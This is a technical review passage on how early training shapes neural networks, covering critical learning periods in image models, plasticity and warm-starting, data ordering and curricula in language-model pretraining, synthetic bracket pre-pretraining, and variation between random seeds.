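Layers that matter most after a tenth of training tend to matter most at the end. This may be due to the architecture, which could make layers in some positions important in any trained network, rather than to what happened early in the particular run. The ranking also doesn't show what each layer computes, so a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that the network keeps the same algorithm. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, the second layer stayed important and kept almost the same weights, while the network's method and its response to swapped labels both changed.

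On current evidence, function is the most durable of the three, provided the data support it often enough. On the full web corpus, where the pronoun rule collapsed, the four rules with plentiful support stayed above 80% accuracy in every seed. Algorithms also seem to last once they have matured, though the evidence comes largely from one well-studied task. Particular components are the least reliable. Li and Sreedhar found that even where the pronoun rule survived, it depended mainly on one head in the last layer, and that head differed between seeds.

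Any training run would tend to keep a rule that continues to lower the loss, whenever it was learned, so the survival of a useful function is not in itself evidence of path dependence. Path dependence is easier to recognise in something the loss doesn't require, such as which attention head performs a function, or an early bias towards the wrong name that later components have to outweigh.

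## Critical learning periods

In biology, a critical period is an early stage of life when a temporary defect in sensory input does lasting harm. A kitten that grows up with one eye covered can permanently lose sight in that eye, while covering it later does much less damage. Researchers can test for a similar effect in artificial networks by training a network first on corrupted data, then on good data, and checking whether it catches up with one trained only on good data.

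### Blurred images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract by shrinking the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10 to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They trained an image network on these blurred pictures for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), then on clear pictures for 160 more. A control network trained only on clear pictures, for 160 epochs.

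When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much worse than the control, with up to three times its error rate. Achille and colleagues then fixed the length of the blur at 40 epochs and varied its start. The harm peaked at around epoch 30, when accuracy normally rises fastest, and late blur did little or no harm. The harm was greater in deeper networks. They found similar critical periods with Adam, with a plain network for handwritten digits, and with a ResNet, a common image network. A ResNet's shortcut connections carry gradients easily to the early layers, so vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause.

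Turning pictures upside down or shuffling the class labels early in training did no lasting harm. Upside-down pictures still contain edges and textures of every size, so the filters the first layers learn from them remain useful for upright pictures. Blurred pictures contain no fine detail, so the first layer learns only smooth filters from them. In a network that switched to clear pictures after the critical period, these filters were still smooth at the end of training. The middle layers, which a normal network relies on most, also remained underdeveloped.

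Replacing the early pictures with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on noise learns nothing about pictures, whereas one trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that they have no fine structure. If so, the lasting harm comes partly from what the network learned early, not just from the time it lost.

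### The rise and fall of Fisher information

Achille and colleagues linked the critical period to the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights would affect the network's predictions. Its total over all weights is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\big\|\nabla_w \ln p_w(y|x)\big\|^2$$

To estimate the trace of the network's Fisher information, one draws an answer y from the network's own predictions for a picture x, computes the gradient of that answer's log probability, and averages the squared length of the gradient over many pictures. The trace rose steeply while the network was learning fast, then fell once accuracy was improving only slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of "information plasticity", after which the network can no longer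 shift work from one layer to another.

Part of the fall in Fisher information may have a simpler explanation, which is that the network becomes more confident. If there are two possible answers and the network gives one of them probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit. Confidence alone cuts the first factor about 38-fold, from 0.25 at even odds to 0.0066 at a logit of 5. An image classifier can become confident about nearly all its training pictures, but a language model can't become confident about nearly all its training text, so its Fisher information need not fall in this way.

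High Fisher information is not reliably good or bad. In the blur experiments, the impaired networks had more of it than healthy ones. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) found the opposite pattern among networks trained on clear pictures with different regularisation. Networks with a higher peak during training tended to have better final accuracy (a correlation of 0.92), while the value at the end of training had no clear relation to accuracy (0.29).

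### Weight decay that matters only early

Golatkar and colleagues tested when regularisation has to be applied by training image networks for 200 epochs and switching weight decay on or off partway through. Networks that used weight decay throughout had a test error of about 5%. Removing it after epoch 100 did not increase the error, but adding it only from epoch 50 left the error at about 7%. In another test, applying weight decay for just 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 points when it began at the start of training, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points at epoch 50.

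The networks' weights still moved considerably whenever weight decay was turned on or off, but they moved among solutions of similar quality. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early training leads a network into a region of good or bad solutions, and that later changes rarely take it out of that region. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) applies this with a method for detecting when the critical period ends, so that engineers can drop compute-intensive parts of the training recipe from then on.

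However, the late windows also applied less weight decay. In SGD, each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch in these runs. A window that began at epoch 50 therefore shrank the weights only about 22% as strongly as one that began at the start. The benefit fell further, to about 13%, so timing itself probably matters, but the experiment exaggerates its importance. The benefit of data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, depended much less on timing.

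### Competition between pathways

Image networks are too complicated to show why an early defect lasts. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) therefore studied networks that only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. Such a network learns a set of modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with some strength S.

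To learn a single mode, a network with two layers needs one weight in each, q and p, whose product should equal S. With squared error, gradient descent changes them at the rates

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=p\,(S-pq),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=q\,(S-pq)$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow. It slows again as the error disappears. With S = 1 and both weights starting at 0.1, the product is 0.01 at first, 0.07 after one unit of time, 0.5 after 2.3 units and 0.97 after 4.

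Now suppose that the network has two pathways, A and B, like two eyes, and adds their outputs. If a pathway has D layers with equal weights, its contribution K grows at the rate

$$\frac{dK_A}{dt}=D\,K_A^{\,2-2/D}\,(S-K_A-K_B)$$

and the same holds for B with the letters exchanged. The remaining error, in brackets, is the same for both pathways. With one layer, the power of K is zero, so both pathways grow equally fast and the difference between them never changes. With two layers, growth is proportional to K, and the ratio between the pathways stays fixed. With three or more, the stronger pathway grows faster even in proportion to its size, so its relative lead widens.

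For example, let S be 1, let both pathways start at 0.01, and block learning in B until A has reached 0.02. Without the block, each pathway would end with a contribution of 0.5. With it, the equation gives these final values:

| Layers per pathway | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.876 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.064 |

In the shallow network, the head start of 0.01 stays at 0.01 and hardly matters. In the four-layer network, A ends up with almost 15 times as much of the mode as B. B never catches up, because once the two contributions add up to 1, no error remains to change either. Both networks get the same head start, so the block is shorter in the shallow one, where a single layer gets from 0.01 to 0.02 much faster. If the block lasts until A has learned the whole mode, B learns nothing at any depth.

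Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern in networks with four layers per pathway by blocking one pathway for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway learned every mode. A block from epoch 400 affected only the weaker modes, which the network had not yet learned, and one from epoch 750 changed almost nothing. The network as a whole learned the same function in all three cases, so the early block changed only where the network computed its answers.

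One experiment tested whether early training harms a network's later answers. Linear networks learned to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table, training first on a table built from ten independent patterns (a table of rank 10) and then on one of rank 5. With 2,000 known entries, a long first stage made the deeper networks worse at filling in the second table. A single-layer network was not harmed, but it could not fill in missing entries even without the first stage. With 4,000 known entries, the three-layer network recovered fully no matter how long the first stage lasted.

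A possible reason the amount of data matters is that a table of higher rank has more free numbers. A 100 × 100 table of rank 5 has 975, and one of rank 11 has 2,079. A network that keeps some extra patterns from its first task can therefore match 2,000 known entries and still be wrong about the rest. With 4,000 known entries, it has far fewer ways to be wrong without raising the training loss. Language models usually train on so much text that they are closer to the case with 4,000 entries, except on subjects that rarely come up.

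### Is the damage permanent?

In the blur experiment, the learning rate also fell by 3% per epoch, including while the pictures were blurred. After 100 blurred epochs, it was at 5% of its starting value. The network still got its 160 clear epochs, but its total step size over them was only 5% of the control network's on the same pictures. After 40 blurred epochs, the total was 30% of the control's.

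Achille and colleagues still found a critical period, although a longer one, when they kept the learning rate constant. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so the network's weights may have changed too slowly throughout training.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet and reset the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when the clear pictures began. After 100 blurred epochs, this is about 21 times the scheduled rate. The reset almost closed the gap between the impaired network and one trained on clear pictures from the start. Smaller resets helped less, and restarting at 0.001, below the scheduled rate, widened the gap. Most of the harm in the original experiment therefore came from combining an early defect with a learning rate too low to undo it, and was avoidable.

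The same remedy works even when the early data are not defective. When new data arrive, engineers would like to continue training an existing network, called a warm start, instead of training a new one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures until they stopped improving, and then on all of them. With Adam, a warm-started ResNet reached 74.4% accuracy on new pictures, against 78.0% for one that started from random weights. With SGD the figures were 51.7% and 56.2%. Logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with a convex loss, lost at most 0.9 points from warm-starting. Warm-started and fresh ResNets fitted the training pictures equally well, so the training loss did not push the warm-started network toward the better solution.

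In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that five to ten epochs on half the data were enough to cause a gap, and that very wide and deep networks also had one. A learning rate ten times higher in the second stage shrank it substantially. In Pawlak's experiments, where the first stage used only 1,000 images, resetting the learning rate to 0.1 eliminated the gap.

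A high learning rate may repair the network by erasing what it learned first. Ash and Adams found settings under which warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. A gentler method was to multiply all the weights by a factor below one and add a little noise before the second stage. Networks treated this way matched fresh ones in less training time.

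Shrinking the weights helps partly because the same update has a larger effect on smaller weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) account for this with an effective learning rate, the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights for Adam and by the squared norm for SGD. They held the norm constant and raised the learning rate again when new pictures arrived. Networks that had started with 10%, 50% or 100% of the pictures then reached the same final accuracy. Raising the rate without controlling the norm worked less well. Doing both also made small transformers grok modular addition, even after several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking.

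These results are good evidence against permanent damage, but some harm is harder to undo. When Pawlak blurred only the pictures of certain classes, the networks later confused those classes with others, and resetting the learning rate helped less. In *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) found a lasting delay in a mathematical model in which a small network learns to imitate a teacher network. Networks that first spent a million steps on a slightly altered teacher still had a higher error after four million steps on the correct teacher than networks trained only on the correct teacher. The model draws its inputs at random instead of repeating a small dataset, so memorisation does not explain the delay.

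The usual learning rate schedule in language model pretraining leaves more room for repair than the one in the blur experiment. When the rate falls linearly to zero, the steps after the first tenth of training make up 81% of the total step size, so training would correct a defect in that tenth far more than it corrected 100 epochs of blur.

### A second language

People who start learning a second language after childhood usually learn it less well, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show either effect. They trained GPT-2 models, which predict the next token, and RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden tokens, each with about 130 million weights. Some models trained on German or Finnish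 for six epochs and then on English for six, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. The training data for each language contained 600 million tokens.

Models that began English late did as well as or slightly better than those that alternated between the two languages from the beginning, both in predicting English text and in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With 48 epochs per language, the two groups did about equally well. The models quickly lost their first language once it was removed from the data, even after 48 epochs of it, but retained it if it stayed in the data alongside the second.

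Both human effects appeared only when Constantinescu and colleagues reduced the models' plasticity by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language, as measured by their Fisher information. A strong penalty preserved the first language but raised the loss on the second by about 1.5 nats.

The learning rate also complicates this result. The models got a new optimiser and a fresh learning rate schedule when the language changed, which is roughly what Pawlak did to remove the critical period in image networks. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the restart may have hidden an effect. Their experiment shows that a language model trained for a long time on one language can learn a second one well, but not that it would do so late in a single schedule with a falling learning rate.

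Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, asked the same question about models trained on recordings of speech to children. They tested how well the models distinguished speech sounds and found no clear critical period. Models that started the second language later tended to do better on it, and the models again forgot the first language.

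### From a defect to a surviving computation

Experiments with defective early data mostly test whether a network can later build something it failed to build at first. Low accuracy after a long period of training on blurred images may mean only that the network never developed detectors for fine detail. It does not show what happened to the detectors the network did develop. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the finished network, as Achille and colleagues did when they found the smooth filters. Training on the same images repeatedly also makes the effects of early defects look more durable than they might be in pretraining, where new text keeps exposing a model's errors.

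The closest test of whether structure learned early from good data survives comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained networks with 109 million weights on clean recordings of one language, then switched abruptly to another. They made the switch while the learning rate was still rising, and the rate never fell afterwards, so a low rate could not have protected what the networks learned first.

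Networks trained on German and then French lost almost all their ability to predict German within about 4,000 updates of the switch. Their accuracy in predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% they scored when the sound was scrambled. On French they reached 93.6%, against 93.7% for networks trained only on French. But their first four layers still represented German speech more like German networks did than one would expect without early German training. This similarity levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. Networks that started with English showed a similar effect, so part of it probably reflects sounds that German and English share.

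When the networks were then trained on German, those that had learned it earlier reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than networks previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than those that had started with English. Swapping the first four layers between a network trained on German then French and one trained only on French removed much of this advantage.

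## How the order of training data shapes the final model

Developers often train language models on broad web text for most of pretraining, then increase the share of code, mathematics and other selected material towards the end. If structure formed early persists, a model trained this way should differ from one that saw the same material in another order.

A difference between two models trained on the same data in different orders can mean several things. One model may have a head start, reaching each level of loss sooner, though the other would catch up with more training. One model may have a lasting deficit, a loss that stays higher than the same network could have reached. Or the two models may reach the same loss with different internal computations. A gap in final loss could reflect either a lasting deficit or a head start that more training would erase, but it provides no evidence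 about whether models with equal loss compute differently.

### Starting with another kind of text

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measure how much early data harms later learning. They call the harm primacy sensitivity:

$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other}}(t)\big)-\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

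N is the number of weights, and ℓ is the loss or error rate on some target data. θ_target(t) are the weights after t steps of a run that began with the target data, and θ_other(t) are the weights after t steps of a run that began with other data. After the first phase, both runs train on the same data, most of it target data. Because of the limit, the value is positive only if the second run has a permanent deficit, so a temporary head start for the first run gives zero.

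The first experiments used image networks with two hidden layers, trained on small pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. For 30,000 steps, one group of networks learned the correct labels while the other memorised random labels. Both groups then trained for another 120,000 steps, three quarters of them on correct labels and the rest on a new set of random ones. Among narrow networks, those that began with random labels ended up much less accurate than those that began with correct ones. This gap shrank steeply with width and almost vanished in the widest networks.

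By the end, accuracy on the first set of random labels had dropped sharply, so the harm persisted after the networks had lost much of what they learned in the first phase. Harwani and Zheng compared the neurons that were most active after the first phase with those most active on the target task at the end. The overlap between the two groups shrank as networks got wider, roughly in line with the gap. Wide networks can apparently learn the second task with neurons that were hardly used for the first, whereas narrow ones have to convert neurons that have already specialised. The evidence is only a correlation, and it does not hold for the most active neurons of all, whose overlap rose again in large networks.

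The language models in the next experiment predicted text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time and had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion weights. They spent the first half of training either on English or on one other corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every model took three steps on English for each step on the other corpus. At all three sizes, the models that started on the other corpus ended with a higher loss on English.

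These groups differ in how much English they saw, as well as in the order of their data. The models that began with English spent 87.5% of their steps on it, and the others 37.5%, so the first group saw 2.3 times as much. If loss is proportional to the amount of English raised to the power −0.1, a plausible value for language models, this difference alone would make the second group's loss about 9% higher.

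This difference would stop mattering in an endless run, but these runs were short. The largest model processed 1.4 billion bytes, or about a third of a token per weight, while developers now commonly use 20 or more. Harwani and Zheng judged each phase long enough for convergence, but models trained this little normally still improve a lot with more text, so the experiment can't distinguish a permanent deficit from too little training on English. This objection is much weaker for the image networks. The group that began with random labels still had 90,000 steps on the correct ones, compared with 120,000 for the other group, and the datasets were small enough for the networks to go through them many times.

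The learning rate is less of a problem here than in the experiments with blurred pictures, where it had already fallen a long way when the clear pictures arrived. In these runs it stayed constant after the first 1,000 steps, so it was still at its peak when English arrived at the halfway point. Nothing was reset at that point, so the optimiser's running averages carried over, but they fade quickly compared with a second half of at least 9,000 steps. However, the runs had no final stage with a falling learning rate, and such a stage might have changed the gap.

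A quarter of the steps in the second phase still used the earlier kind of data, which matters more for persistence. Harwani and Zheng included these steps to maintain the early structure, which their small models might otherwise have lost. Both groups received them, so these steps alone can't have created the gap, but they may have kept it open by continuing to train the networks on data that favoured keeping their specialised neurons. The result therefore doesn't show whether early structure survives once the data stop supporting it.

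The language model runs also don't clearly show that larger models are harmed less, because Harwani and Zheng trained the larger models for longer so that their capacity would still be limited relative to their data. The evidence that size protects a network comes mainly from the image experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) used the word "ossification" for cases in which small models pretrained on ordinary text learned Python worse than small models that started from random weights. This happened when there was plenty of Python to learn from. Both groups trained on the same amount of Python, so less Python training can't explain the difference.

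### Mixing later material in early

Harwani and Zheng also tested a remedy they call exposure therapy. At each step of both phases, the scheduled batch had a 30% chance of being replaced by a batch from a fixed tenth of the English data. In the models with 1 billion weights, this lowered the loss on English in every combination of corpora, and it also lowered the average loss over English and the other corpus.

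The remedy again changes the amount of training on each corpus. It raises English from 37.5% to 56% of the steps, which could explain the better English and may also explain the better average. Each further batch from a corpus usually lowers the loss less than the one before, so the average loss over two corpora should be lowest when the steps are split fairly evenly. The remedy's 56% is closest to an even split, followed by 37.5% without the remedy and 87.5% in the models that began with English. The average losses generally followed the same order, with the remedy best and the English-first models worst. The amounts therefore predict the ranking without assuming that early training has a special role.

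In small text classifiers, smaller models needed a larger share of their batches replaced to restore 90% of normal accuracy, up to 20–30% in the smallest. This fits the idea that small networks have less spare capacity for data seen later in training.

The case for early mixing is stronger when the later material is scarce. An organisation with a small specialist collection usually saves it for fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on that collection alone. In experiments with models of 1 billion weights, some models also trained on the collection during pretraining, where it made up a few per cent of the 200 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, their loss on new specialist text was lower than that of models trained on the collection only at the end, by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Repeating the collection more often in the final stage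 would not have closed the gap, because every model continued fine-tuning until its loss on held-out specialist text stopped improving.

Still, the timing may matter less than mixing the specialist passages with general text. When they were mixed, the models could train on the same passages more than 30 times without badly overfitting them, whereas in fine-tuning their loss on new examples began to rise after about five passes. When the specialist collection was smaller, starting to mix it in later in pretraining worked better than starting at the beginning. If the benefit came mainly from training on the passages while the network was still plastic, the earliest start should have been best for smaller collections too.

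### The same passages, sorted differently

To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to keep the training material fixed. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*. They trained Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, papers and other text. Every run used the same 2,048-token passages, either shuffled or sorted from low to high by one of three scores: the average age at which people learn the words, the average frequency of the words, or the variety of the verbs. At 1 billion weights, they tested only the shuffled order and the verb-variety order.

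To compare training runs, Elgaar and Amiri described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their overall size, and fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five phases. The smallest networks went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the data, and differed only in how long they spent in each. This is weak evidence that they learned the same things, because such statistics tend to change in similar ways in any long run, and two networks could have the same 14 statistics while using different circuits.

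The order of the training data affected how training ended in small models. Under the shuffled order, their loss fell and then rose again towards the end of the 300 billion tokens. At the same time, a few directions came to dominate the output layer, which produces the next-token probabilities. Elgaar and Amiri interpret this as a sign that the layer had reached its capacity. The sorted orders avoided the late change in models of up to 160 million weights. At 410 million weights the orders hardly differed, and at 1 billion the differences were also smaller than in the small models. Runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens would not have shown the effect, because the orders looked alike until then.

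Only the two smallest model sizes were trained with three seeds, so for larger models the effect of order is hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs. The direction of sorting did matter in a control with 31 million weights, where ordering the passages from high verb variety to low removed much of the accuracy advantage gained from the opposite order.

Sorting also changes when each subject appears. The frequency order, for example, places more code near the start, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text near the end. Sorting changes the last passages as much as the first. The frequency order ends with text that includes long strings of a repeated letter, and the verb order ends with word lists for language learners. A model might do badly on a test because the relevant text came long before the end of training and later updates overwrote what the model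 had learned. Differences between models trained on different orders therefore don't necessarily come from early training.

### A small advantage that lasts

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1.5 billion weights from the same initial weights and on the same 100 billion tokens, changing mainly which examples came first. In one run, they moved examples useful for forming an induction-like circuit, which copies what followed an earlier match, into the first 1.2 billion tokens. Each subject kept its place in the schedule, so, unlike sorting by word frequency, the change did not bring code or web text forward.

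Chen and colleagues selected the examples by using a smaller model to estimate how strongly each one affected the part of the circuit that finds the match. They made the estimate at a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming. Examples chosen this way worked better than examples chosen with the finished model, which suggests that the data that help build a circuit partly differ from the data that activate it afterwards.

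The reordered run ended with a perplexity of 12.5034 and the ordinary run with 12.5580. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so the difference in loss is

$$\ln\frac{12.5580}{12.5034}\approx 0.0044\ \text{nats per token}$$

This difference is small, but late in training even small improvements take a lot of training. The ordinary run improved by only 0.0037 nats over its last 18 billion tokens. After 82 billion tokens, the reordered run already had a lower perplexity than the ordinary run had at the end.

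Chen and colleagues trained only one pair of models for 100 billion tokens, and the reordered data lowered perplexity by 0.43%. They also trained three pairs with different initial weights for 3 billion tokens, and the reordered data lowered perplexity in all three, by 1.00%, 1.26% and 1.58%. The early benefit is therefore fairly well supported, but the long-run benefit is less certain. The three short comparisons have a standard deviation of about 0.29 percentage points. If long runs vary as much as short ones, the 0.43% gain is only about 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

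The reordered model was better in all six subject areas at the end, but all six results come from the same pair of models. The gain was also uneven, at 1.4% on Chinese web text and 0.2–0.3% everywhere else, which a better copying circuit does not obviously explain.

Smaller tests suggest that the order of examples within the early stretch matters slightly. A model with 160 million weights did best overall when it first saw examples that train two parts of the circuit together, and then examples that concentrate on the part that finds the match. After 2.5 billion tokens, this order gave a perplexity of 7.669, against 7.687 for an interleaved order and 7.702 for the reverse. On web text, the ranking was the opposite. Each order was run only once, and the overall differences were at most 0.0043 nats, so chance could account for much of them.

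The length of the early stretch mattered too. In the large model, perplexity after 3 billion tokens was 25.92 without the selected examples at the start, 25.68 when they filled the first 1.2 billion tokens, and 25.78 when they filled the first 2 billion. The circuit had formed by 1.2 billion tokens, so training longer on the selected examples probably left less time for other learning.

### A short start on brackets

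Early training data can influence later learning even if it contains no natural text. In pre-pretraining, a network with random weights trains briefly on an artificial language before it starts on ordinary text. One popular language consists only of brackets of many types. Every opening bracket must eventually be closed, but the pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained networks on such brackets for 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. They then reset the optimiser and the learning rate schedule and trained them on 21 billion tokens of ordinary material. They tested models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, each on four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics, and averaged the scores from ten benchmarks over the second half of training.

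Models that spent their first 500 steps on brackets outscored models that started directly on ordinary text by an average of 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The largest gain at 3 billion weights came with a mixture of mostly web text, where three seeds gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Another mixture brought no gain at that size. A control group that spent its first 500 steps on ordinary text instead gained only 0.2 points at 3 billion weights, so the extra steps do not explain the benefit.

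The advantage also lasted in longer runs. After 100 billion tokens, when brackets made up only about 1% of training, models with 3 billion weights that had started with brackets were still 1.2 points ahead on the web-heavy mixture and 1.6 points ahead on pure web text. On the web-heavy mixture, the model that had started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model that had not took 84 billion to reach 62.0. A single model with 7 billion weights was 1.0 point ahead after 75.5 billion tokens.

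Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for earlier researchers' idea that nested brackets prepare a network for grammar. Scores on a test that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical sentences improved reliably in only one of the 12 combinations of size and mixture. Predictions on a test where the model sees a list of nouns twice improved in all 12, reliably in seven. Matching a bracket and repeating a list both require the network to find a particular earlier position, so these results suggest that training on brackets teaches it to retrieve earlier material.

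Other artificial tasks also fit the retrieval explanation. Starting training on a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule helped almost as much as starting on brackets, although the grid involves no grammar. Predicting the grid's next state requires looking up the same place in the previous one. The explanation is incomplete, however. In one of the three seeds on the web-heavy mixture, performance on the list test got slightly worse while the benchmark average rose as usual.

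A poorly chosen initial task can hurt a model more than a well-chosen one helps it. When the initial task was to remove duplicates from a list, models with 3 billion weights scored 7.2 points lower on average over the second half of training, long after their 500 steps on the task. This task requires tracking only which tokens have occurred, not their positions. The scores varied by 6 to 9 points between checkpoints, depending on the mixture, so the models may have been recovering from a temporary deficit.

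### Why the gains are hard to reproduce

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, got much less regular results. They trained smaller models on English, Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish and Albanian, using four bracket languages and two tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They measured how many fewer tokens a model needed to match the final loss of one trained without the artificial start. They noted that an earlier report of a 33% reduction in tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, came from a single run.

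Every set-up had three seeds. The smallest models, with 154 million weights excluding word embeddings, covered 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer. The artificial start helped in all three seeds for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for 6, and had mixed results for 22. If each seed had been equally likely to gain or lose, we would expect about 6 consistent gains, 6 consistent losses and 36 mixed results. The artificial start therefore seems to help more often than it would by chance, although several combinations share the same comparison models and so are not fully independent.

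English did best, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations. One set-up, with 128 types of properly nested brackets and the Llama tokenizer, helped in every seed of all six languages. The other tokenizer gave less stable results. It splits each number into digits, and numbers stand for the brackets here, so a network has to read several tokens to recognise one bracket.

These findings conflict less with the gains at larger scale than they first appear to. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 32 times as many tokens of natural text as the smaller study and 32 times as many tokens per step, which makes each update less noisy. The larger models also trained mostly on English web text, which suits English-language benchmarks, and English gave the most favourable results in the smaller study as well. Under those conditions, a modest real benefit could appear fairly regularly, yet still be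 hidden by the variation between short runs. But the larger study had only one run per set-up, except for the web-heavy mixture at 3 billion weights, so it does not rule out similar instability in the other set-ups.

The two studies have consistent findings about grammar. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected crossing brackets to help most in languages where grammatical links between words often cross, but found no such relation. Almost none of the more than 20 linguistic properties they tested reliably predicted the benefit.

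### Head start or different solution

In the long runs of Chen and colleagues, the reordered model's lead in loss stayed between 0.0043 and 0.0044 nats from 75 to 100 billion tokens. Over that range the learning curve flattened, with the ordinary run's loss falling about eight times as fast between 75 and 80 billion tokens as between 95 and 100 billion. If the reordered model had been a fixed number of tokens ahead, its lead should have shrunk, so the advantage does not seem to be a simple head start. The early examples may have led to a better solution, or the falling learning rate may have preserved a difference that longer training at a higher rate would have removed.

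The difference between the two models does not seem to be an early circuit that only one of them had. Chen and colleagues followed 272 examples and counted those that a model got wrong because it could not use information in the text. By 1.2 billion tokens, neither model had any such failures. The attention heads that ranked highest for using this information also changed completely between an early checkpoint and the end of training.

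Forming the circuit earlier may instead have made other things easier to learn. In a separate experiment, models of 350 million weights, with and without the special start, later received the same training on a set of facts. On questions that required choosing between a remembered fact and one in the text, the model with the special start had a loss of 2.970 nats per answer token, compared with 3.050 for the model without it. An early structure could have a lasting effect in this way even if later training replaces its components.

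Elgaar and Amiri's grammar tests are closer to evidence of different solutions. The table gives accuracy at the end of training on two of these tests. One covers clauses in which the verb's object has moved to the front, as in "what she bought", and the other covers phrases such as "at least two".

| Weights | Moved objects, verb order | Moved objects, shuffled | "At least", frequency order | "At least", shuffled |
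|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| 31 million | 74.2% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| 70 million | 77.5% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| 160 million | 76.2% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| 410 million | 82.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

The differences are large in small models, but both reverse sign at 410 million weights. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the results differed between data orders, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The models also differed in overall stability, so some of the gaps may exist because one model was better overall.

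Comparing models at a single checkpoint can be even more misleading, because the gap between them can change quickly. Yamaguchi and colleagues started one model on brackets and compared it with a model trained without them. On the web-heavy mixture, the bracket model was 10.3 points behind on the grammar test at 42 billion tokens but only 1.2 points behind at 63 billion. After 100 billion tokens of pure web text, the bracket model scored 64.4% on the grammar test, against 79.9% for the other model, although the bracket model had the higher benchmark average. A gap that large at one checkpoint isn't enough to show that the two models reached very different solutions.

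A better test would average over neighbouring checkpoints of two models with equal loss. Chen and colleagues' long runs nearly provide such a pair, because the reordered model reached the ordinary model's final loss somewhere between 80 and 82 billion tokens. Its learning rate was still higher at that point, so a fair comparison would first let the rate fall and then check that the losses still matched. If the two models still differed consistently across several seeds, the order of the data would have changed more than the speed of learning.

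## How far apart different random seeds end up

To attribute a difference between two models to the order of their data, researchers have to know how much models differ when only the seed changes. The seed of a Pythia model determines its initial weights and the order of its data. It also determines which documents share a training passage, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them into passages of equal length.

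Models trained with different random seeds usually reach almost the same loss, but their predictions in individual contexts differ considerably. There is less evidence about how much their behaviour differs on inputs unlike the training data.

### Nearly the same loss

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million weights for 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text, then measured their loss on other text. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats across five runs that differed in both initial weights and data order. It was 0.0076 across five runs that differed only in initial weights, and 0.0072 across five that differed only in data order.

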